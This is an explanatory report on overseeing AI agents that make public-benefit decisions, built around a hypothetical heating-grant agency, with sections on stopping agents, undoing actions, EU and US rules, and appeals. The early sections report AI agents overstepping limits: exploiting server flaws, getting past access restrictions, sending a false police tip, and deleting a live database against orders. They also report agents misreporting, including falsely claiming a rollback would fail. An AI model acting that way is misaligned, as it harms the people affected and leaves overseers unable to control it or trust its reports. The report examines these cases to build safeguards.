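It isn't clear why detection took so long. The test was meant to use live websites, so a monitor for unexpected internet access would not have flagged anything. A submitted form also looks much like a completed task. On 9 September, Anthropic described a search of 481 million transcripts, but it reported only cases at least as severe as the break-ins, and a false tip is less severe.

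On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups what its models had done into four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages the model could fetch

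Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

That judgement may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check it. The Philadelphia police could check their own records and publicly object to how Anthropic had handled the matter, but for the unnamed organisations, readers have little evidence besides Anthropic's own account.

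Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits this description less obviously than the other cases, because anyone may submit a tip through a public form. A better safeguard in that case would have been a rule allowing tests to read live websites but not send them anything.

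Anthropic told Fortune that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more dependable because it works however the model behaves, but it makes the tests less realistic and does not restrict agents that customers run.

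Philadelphia police officials responded by meeting Anthropic representatives, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*. The Trump administration warned AI companies to secure their systems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). Anthropic's rival OpenAI had also disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September.

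### A deleted database

The false tip did little damage because a spam filter caught it. An agent from the software company Replit did more harm in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an application and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

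The deletion was over before Lemkin knew about it, so nobody stopped it. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent's answer was that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Masad publicly confirmed the deletion.

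Replit's remedy was to add a limit outside the model, where Lemkin had relied on an instruction. The false answer about the rollback matters just as much for anyone handling an incident, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

Such answers are fairly common. Among the public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known. It acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent wrote "No problems occurred". These reports are another reason to rely on logs and backups when reconstructing an incident.

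Users often don't get their data back. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% ended with users permanently losing some or all of the data. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since public reports over-represent serious harm.

### Stopping the agent

Telling an agent to stop isn't a stopping procedure, as the Meta researcher discovered while hers was deleting her email. The heating agency needs steps that work without the model's cooperation, and it should begin with the actions that are hardest to take back:

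1. **Block outgoing actions.** The proxy refuses all payments, letters and changes to records.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The agency cancels the agent's tokens and any that the agent has passed on. Because some services may accept a cancelled token until it expires, the payments system should also reject every request that names the agent.
3. **Clear the queues.** Payment orders may be waiting at the bank and letters at the printing company. Staff should hold them instead of deleting them, since most are probably correct and all of them are evidence.
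4. **Halt the sub-agents.** Staff use the shared task numbers to find every agent that is still working on the main agent's behalf.
5. **Save the evidence.** Someone copies the logs, settings and model version before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
6. **Hand the work to staff.**

The last step, a full stop, is the hardest because it makes all but a few of the households entitled to a grant wait. At 15 minutes each, the four reviewers can decide 96 applications a day, while 1,000 arrive. About 620 of those come from entitled households, of which the agent would have approved 600 and wrongly refused 20.

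The agency should therefore be able to stop part of the agent's work. If the fault is in the refusals, the agency can withdraw only the agent's permission to propose refusals and let approvals continue. If the agent is paying a fraudster, the agency should stop the payments and let the agent keep reading documents. This is another reason to give each task its own permission.

Any reviewer should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, and only the system's owner should be able to restart it. A false alarm delays grants by an hour or two. A reviewer who has to find the head of department first may lose an hour, during which the agent pays out another 20,000 euros.

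The agency also has to rehearse all this, preferably on an ordinary working day and with little warning. It should measure the time from the order to the agent's last action, then restore a backup to check that it is complete. The first rehearsal may well show that only one person knows how to revoke the tokens, and that she is away. Staff also need to stay able to decide grants without the agent. IMDA's framework warns that an organisation whose staff lose their skills may struggle to keep working when its agents are unavailable. The reviewers' four practice files a day also help maintain these skills.

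### What the agency can undo

Restoring a backup is a crude remedy for a live system. If the agency restored its whole case database to last week's version, it would lose five days of correct decisions along with the wrong ones. It needs to be able to reverse only particular actions.

*Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a method database engineers use for undoing a partly finished job. They divide a long job into steps and write a compensating step for each one to undo it. If the agent approves a grant, reserves 230 euros in the budget and orders a payment that fails, the software works backwards, releasing the reservation and then withdrawing the approval.

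A compensating step doesn't always restore the earlier situation. How close it comes depends on whether anyone outside the agency has already felt the effect:

| What went wrong | What the agency can do |
|---|---|
| The agent recorded a wrong income, and nobody has used it yet | Restore the old figure |
| A wrong payment is still in the queue | Cancel it |
| The wrong household has received the money | Ask for it back, though the household may have spent it |
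| A wrong refusal went out yesterday | Pay the grant and apologise |
| A wrong refusal went out in January and it is now April | Pay the grant and perhaps compensation, but the household has already gone through the winter without it |
| The agent emailed a diagnosis to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it, tell the applicant and perhaps compensate her |

Who pays the compensation depends on liability. The agency has more control over timing, and can delay actions that it can't undo. If it holds refusal letters until the next morning, a sample check or an alert could catch a bad batch overnight, but applicants would wait one more day.

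Correcting one file isn't enough if the same fault affected others. When the auditor finds that file 5108 left out a son at college, staff can search the trail for every refusal with a college letter on file and a recorded household of one. They should reopen those cases without waiting for each applicant to complain.

### Duties to suspend and report

The AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), in the European Commission's copy, a deployer must monitor the system while using it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay".

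The article mentions suspending the system but not suspending part of it. The heating agency would arguably comply if it switched off refusals and kept approvals running, since the approvals pose no such risk. The agency would be wise to agree this with the authority beforehand, because suspending the whole system could leave hundreds of eligible households waiting each day.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules for providers itself. Under the Act, serious incidents include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

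Those rules are in Article 73. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and in any case within a fixed time of becoming aware of it:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

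The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate. To preserve the evidence, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

One miscounted household probably isn't a serious incident. A pattern of refusing foreign applicants more often than others with the same income might well be one, as a breach of anti-discrimination law. Many cases between these two are unclear, including 16 ordinary mistakes a day.

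The deadlines also start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that doesn't check its systems often will rarely report late. If Article 73 had applied to the false tip in Philadelphia, the nine days that Anthropic took to notify the police would have fallen within the 15-day limit, and the 72 days before that wouldn't have counted. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after the sale, but none of these rules bind the heating agency yet.

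### Sixty working days

The call to the police came 81 days after the false tip, or about 58 working days. A similar delay at the heating agency would do far more harm, because its agent repeats its mistakes every day. Review misses 16 wrong refusals a day, so over 60 working days 960 people would go without a grant they were entitled to. At 200 euros each, the agency would owe them 192,000 euros.

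It would also have trouble finding them. Over those 60 days the agency sends 23,760 refusals, and rechecking them all at 15 minutes each would take 5,940 hours. The four reviewers would need almost 250 working days, even if they reviewed no new applications.

Regular sampling shortens the delay. Suppose a quarter of the wrong refusals, or four a day, come from miscounted college students. An auditor who reads 20 random files a day and can recognise the mistake has a 95% chance of finding a case within 15 working days. By then the mistake will have affected about 60 households, compared with 240 after 60 working days, and a search of the trail can find most of the others. If the fault began in early January, the agency could pay those households before the end of the month. After 60 working days, it would be late March.

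## Notice, explanation and appeal for affected people

The person who receives a wrong refusal has the strongest reason to find the error, and often the best evidence of it. The applicant in file 5108 knows that her son still counts as part of her household, which both the agent and the hurried reviewer missed. But she didn't choose the agent and can't see its settings or its log. Her letter says that her income is above the limit, which is true of the limit the agency applied. Unless someone tells her that the agency counted her as living alone, she has little reason to object.

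To use what she knows, she first has to find out that a tool was used in the decision and what it relied on, and then reach someone who is required to reconsider it. EU law has a rule for each step, but the rules differ in scope and starting date, and several of the resulting gaps affect the heating agency's applicants.

### Being told that a tool took part

Article 26(11) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's copy, requires deployers to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty covers systems that only assist, so the heating agency couldn't avoid it by pointing to its reviewers' signatures. But the paragraph doesn't specify when people must be told, or require the agency to explain what the system did or how to object, so a sentence on page four of the application form might be enough.

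Employees are better protected than grant applicants. Under Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A union that hears about a new shift-planning tool in advance can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Grant applicants have no union, and each learns about the agent separately, if at all.

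Legislators postponed both duties under the Act to December 2027, and the heating agency's existing system could be exempt from them until August 2030. Until then, applicants have to rely on other rules. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions with significant effects. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The Future of Privacy Forum lists it among the rules that began to apply in August 2026. Article 50 would cover a chatbot that takes applications, but probably not a letter that a reviewer signs.

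The best place for a notice is the refusal letter, because the applicant needs it when she is refused. If the agency mentions the AI agent only on the application form, she may have forgotten it by then.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

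CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company refused to add to what it had already told her, citing trade secrets. It had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so she couldn't have used it to work out why the phone company had turned her down.

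An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. She then tried to have the ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna decided that the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing new. CK went back to court, and that court appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

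In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose is to let her contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must make clear which of her data the system used. A company can't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, and it can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

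A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person gets to see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

This is a strong ruling for applicants, but the EU court in Luxembourg issued it more than five years after CK won in Austria, in a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract. Few people would pursue a case for that long, and someone who needs heating this winter can't wait years for an answer.

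### What a useful explanation contains

The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is attractive because most people can understand it and the company can give it without revealing its formula.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how well counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. It defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. This requires more than helping them understand the decision, as file 5108 shows. The agency could truthfully write, "If your income had been 201 euros lower, you would have received the grant." The applicant would understand this but learn nothing about the mistake. A different counterfactual, "If your household had two members,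 you would have received the grant," would reveal the mistake immediately.

Both sentences describe the same decision correctly. The agency could choose the less useful one without bad intent, since income is the obvious thing to mention in a refusal based on it. A safer rule is to list every fact the decision depended on. The letter could say that software read her documents and proposed the refusal, that the agency counted one person in her household with an income of 14,200 euros, and that the limit for one person is 14,000. It could also ask her to ring a named office if any of this is wrong.

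Such a letter can leave out how the language model works, because an applicant can correct the size of her household without knowing why the agent miscounted it. An expert looking for discrimination would need much more, including results for other applicants, which an individual letter can't provide.

Article 15(1)(h) is limited to decisions covered by Article 22, which are solely automated. The agency would say that a reviewer decides each case, so the applicant would have to show that the reviewer's part was too small to count, as in the SCHUFA case, where the credit scores had in effect decided the bank's loans. She could more easily ask for her file, though she would have to think of doing so. Article 15 also gives everyone access to their own personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision, so the agency should have to disclose the entry "household of one". The GDPR lets her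 have inaccurate data corrected.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's own right to an explanation would fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human signs off on the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure.

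BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge decisions without insight into the reasons. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues in a more sceptical analysis that the right may have little practical effect, because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But the two rights don't overlap much for the heating agency, since the GDPR's may not apply when a reviewer signs the decision.

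It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read on its own, it has applied for four months.

An applicant could make a decent case for this reading. The legislators rewrote the list of starting dates and left Article 86 out of the delay. They said the delay was needed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were lacking, and an agency needs neither to explain why it refused someone. Annex III already lists public benefits, so it is clear which systems the article covers.

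Her case has two problems. First, the rule that makes a system on that list legally high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, so arguably no system meets Article 86's description until then. Second, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the high-risk rules start only if the systems later change significantly in design. That limit covers the whole Act, "operators" includes deployers, and any system in use today entered service before December 2027.

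The second problem is probably decisive, because even a court that accepted her reading of Article 86 would have trouble ruling for her because of Article 111(2). The right therefore almost certainly has no practical effect before December 2027, and if the agency keeps its present design, its applicants may have to wait until August 2030. An agency that wants to treat people decently can explain its decisions now, before the law requires it.

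### The right to contest a decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles people to "obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest a solely automated decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls contestability the backbone of Article 22, but notes that the regulation gives little detail about it. Under the GDPR's general rules, an organisation must normally tell the person within a month what it has done about their request. But the regulation doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case or the organisation to correct similar cases.

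It also directly covers only decisions based on a contract or on the person's consent. A public agency would normally rely on the third exception, a law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. The applicant's right to contest would then depend on what her national parliament wrote into the law and on her country's ordinary rules on appeals against public authorities.

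The ordinary appeal rules may well be the better protection. In most European countries, a refused applicant can file an objection with the authority and then go to court, without having to prove that a machine was involved. But a judge usually reviews one file, while the agent may have made the same mistake in hundreds.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, though some sectors have rules. Since the 1970s, for example, lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Two states are about to go further, and 1 January 2027 is an important date in both.

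California's privacy regulator issued rules under the state's consumer privacy law in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and usually let people opt out. For many decisions, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

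The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. In practice, each company decides for itself whether its reviewers meet this test. The regulations also don't cover public agencies.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the broad AI law Colorado passed in 2024 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement in May 2026. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, so human involvement alone doesn't remove a tool from its scope. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a deployer must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days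 of an adverse outcome. People can also have wrong data corrected and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". According to a separate General Assembly summary, deployers must also notify people before using the technology and keep compliance records for at least three years.

Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines an adverse outcome to include a materially worse price, so someone who gets an expensive loan could qualify as well as someone who gets none. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A company with something like the heating agent has an obvious incentive to argue that its tool only drafts. That argument should fail if the draft proposes an outcome, since the tool then does more than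 present information.

People in Colorado would also depend heavily on the attorney general, who enforces the law. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* created no new right for individuals to sue. The law's starting date isn't quite certain. Skadden says it depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Skadden also reports on a federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws.

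### Robodebt

People also had legal rights to object in the worst known failures of automated government decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no AI in the modern sense, is the clearest case.

From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the software divided annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns 13,000 Australian dollars in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have underreported her income in all 13 fortnights on benefits and to owe money.

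The government asked people to explain the difference, in some cases with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, it used the average. Partly because officials no longer checked each case, contacts rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the scheme ended, the government had used averaging to claim about 1.76 billion dollars from roughly 433,000 people, and 381,000 of them had paid at least some of it.

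Some people who objected won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt, and he decided several other cases the same way. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were public. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero and then argued that she had nothing left to sue about.

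A second case ended the practice. The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund to recover an alleged debt, and in November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. It later refunded what people had paid and agreed to a settlement that included 112 million dollars in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

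A competent and independent person heard the appeals of Carney's applicants and reached the right answer. But no rule obliged the department to apply that answer to other people with the same kind of debt, so the appeals did not help them for more than two and a half years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

AI played a limited part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for officials to check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and that the officials were given no information on why the model had selected an application. They had to work out possible reasons for themselves.

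The harshest effects came from how people interpreted the law. If a parent hadn't paid, or couldn't document, a small part of her own share of the costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Officials judged that many of them had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which usually prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

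Most objections were judged on the same all-or-nothing reading of the law. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019, so a parent could go through every stage of appeal and still lose. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for its treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped, including its long delays in handling their objections. The families still waited years for compensation. When parents finally got their files in 2019, many pages were almost entirely blacked out.

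A persistent lawyer, two news organisations and a few members of parliament exposed the scale of the problem. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice". The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. It isn't clear how many of them the model selected, because officials also selected families in other ways, including through investigations of whole childcare agencies, so the model's error rate is unknown. A better model might have spared some families a check, but the repayment rule would still have been disproportionate.

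### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's system is the only one of these with a usable error rate. MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, compared claims with employers' records and accused people of fraud. It followed fixed rules, one of which spread a person's quarterly earnings across weeks in which she hadn't worked. Robodebt later had much the same flaw.

The system sent the accused a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest. By the time many people learned of the accusation, their 30 days to appeal had passed and the state was taking their wages or tax refunds.

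Lawyers who represented unemployed people noticed how many of the accusations made no sense. A federal lawsuit followed in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It then had to review its old cases:

| How the agency had made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by software | 40,195 | about 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |

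Software alone had wrongly accused some 34,000 people. The second row offers little reassurance, since staff had taken part in almost 10,000 wrong findings. Staff may also have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that human involvement halved the error rate.

When a fixed rule is wrong, the other affected cases are easier to find than when the heating agent is wrong. Once a court has decided that averaging is unlawful, every debt based on averaging is suspect, and the government can list them. A language model may miscount one household because of a college letter and another because of a lodger. An appeal against the first decision does little to reveal the error in the second, so somebody has to find out why the agent was wrong before anyone can identify similar cases.

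### How few people appeal

Appeals can bring such mistakes to light only if people make them, and American health insurance gives an idea of how rarely they do. KFF, a health policy research organisation, collects the figures that insurers report to the government. For 2023 they were:

| Type of refusal | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
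| Claims under plans from the federal insurance marketplace | under 1% | 44% |
| Requests for treatment under Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for people over 65 | 11.7% | 81.7% |

The rate is higher for the second kind of appeal, possibly because doctors often help with it and the patient usually still needs the treatment. A refused claim, by contrast, typically means a bill for treatment already received.

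People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that 82% of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth similarly generalize from appeals to all refusals. They allege that an AI tool used in deciding on nursing care has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if both figures are right, the reversals come from a very small and unusual group of patients.

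The low appeal rates show that an organisation can't treat silence as agreement. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults didn't know or didn't believe they had a right to an outside appeal. Others are presumably too ill or too busy to appeal, or too worried about angering an organisation they depend on. People refused a heating grant probably face the same obstacles with less help, since no doctor has an interest in the grant being paid.

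### Two appeals in a hundred

Suppose 2% of the heating agency's refused applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong. The agency issues 396 refusals a day, 16 of them wrong. It gets about eight appeals a day, of which an average of 0.32 come from wrongly refused households. An appeal reviewer therefore sees a wrongful refusal about once every three days, and the agency issues 48 of them in that time.

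The appeal figures would also make the agency look better than it was. If the appeal reviewers made no mistakes, they would reject 96% of appeals, and the head of grants could tell the minister that the agent was nearly always right. The figures would leave out the wrongly refused households that didn't appeal.

The assumption that wrongly refused people are no more likely to appeal than other refused people is pessimistic. Even if 10% of them appealed, five times the assumed rate, only 1.6 of the 16 wrongful refusals each day would reach a reviewer. Letters that tell people which facts to check could raise the rate further, but the agency would still need its own random checks at any realistic appeal rate. A good appeal system should also use each case to do more than correct one file.

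### Designing the appeal

An appeal first needs an independent reviewer who didn't sign the refusal and preferably doesn't work for the head of grants. She should read the documents and the applicant's objection before the agent's draft, so that the draft doesn't anchor her. She also needs the power to order payment. If she can only recommend a second look, the file goes back to a reviewer who has 3.6 minutes for it. But an independent reviewer can improve only the cases that reach her, and Carney's rulings show how little difference that can make.

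Paying people while they appeal protects them from the effects of delay. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits, because someone who can't buy food can't be expected to fight a long case. The rule protects people who already receive a benefit, but not new applicants, who may need the money just as much.

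At the present appeal rate, the agency would advance about 1,600 euros a day, nearly all of it to households that turn out not to be entitled. It could ask for the money back but would not always get it. The larger worry is that more refused households would appeal just to get the advance. If all of them did, the daily cost would be 79,200 euros. For a one-off grant, it would be better to require a decision within five working days during winter and to pay provisionally only if the agency misses that deadline. People with hopeless cases would then gain nothing by appealing, as long as the agency decided on time.

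Reopening similar cases does the most good for the money. Suppose again that four of the 16 daily errors come from miscounted college students. If 2% of the affected households appeal, the first such appeal arrives after 12.5 working days on average, by which time the mistake has affected about 50 households. Only one household gets its grant if the reviewer corrects just that file, but if her decision requires the agency to search the audit trail for the same mistake, most of the 50 get theirs and the agency can stop repeating it.

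Waiting for an appeal is slower than checking files at random. The agency would have to wait until 149 households had been affected, which would take about 37 working days, to be 95% sure that at least one had appealed. The auditor, who reads 20 files a day, needs 15 days for the same confidence. The agency needs both appeals and audits, because an applicant may recognise an error that an auditor can't see in the file, such as the omission of a lodger whom nobody mentioned in writing.

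The duty to reopen has to bind the agency even when it would prefer to settle quietly. Otherwise it could pay whoever objects most persistently and keep refusing the rest, as the Australian department did with Masterton. The appeal reviewer could prevent this by publishing each successful type of objection, without names, and reporting to the audit office how many similar files the agency found.

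### Cost and gaming

Managers will object that all this is expensive. If each appeal takes an hour, eight appeals a day already take more time than one reviewer has for reviews. If clearer letters raised the appeal rate to 10%, the agency would get about 40 appeals a day and need almost seven reviewers to handle them. That would be a serious expense for an agency that employs four people to check refusals.

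The errors already cost wrongly refused households 3,200 euros a day. Appeals move some of that cost back to the agency, which has the power to reduce it. Many objections would also take much less than an hour to handle. If the applicant rings to say that her son is at college and the college letter is on file, a clerk can check this in a few minutes. If appeals about the same mistake keep arriving, fixing the agent is cheaper than hiring people to answer them.

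The other common objection, that explanations teach people to cheat, has some merit. An applicant who learns that she is 200 euros above the income limit may report 300 euros less next year. But anyone can already read the limit in the grant rules. Telling her which income and household size the agency recorded doesn't help her forge a payslip, and a forged payslip still wouldn't match the tax register.

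The agency can, however, reasonably leave a fraud check out of its letters, provided that the check only sends a file to a person and never justifies a refusal by itself. If the agency explained that it examines applications more closely when the bank account is less than a month old, fraudsters would open their accounts earlier. If an applicant disputes the secrecy, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a workable model in which a court or the data protection authority sees the details and decides what she may know. A household refused because its income is above the limit should be told how many people the agency thinks live there, without having to use that procedure.
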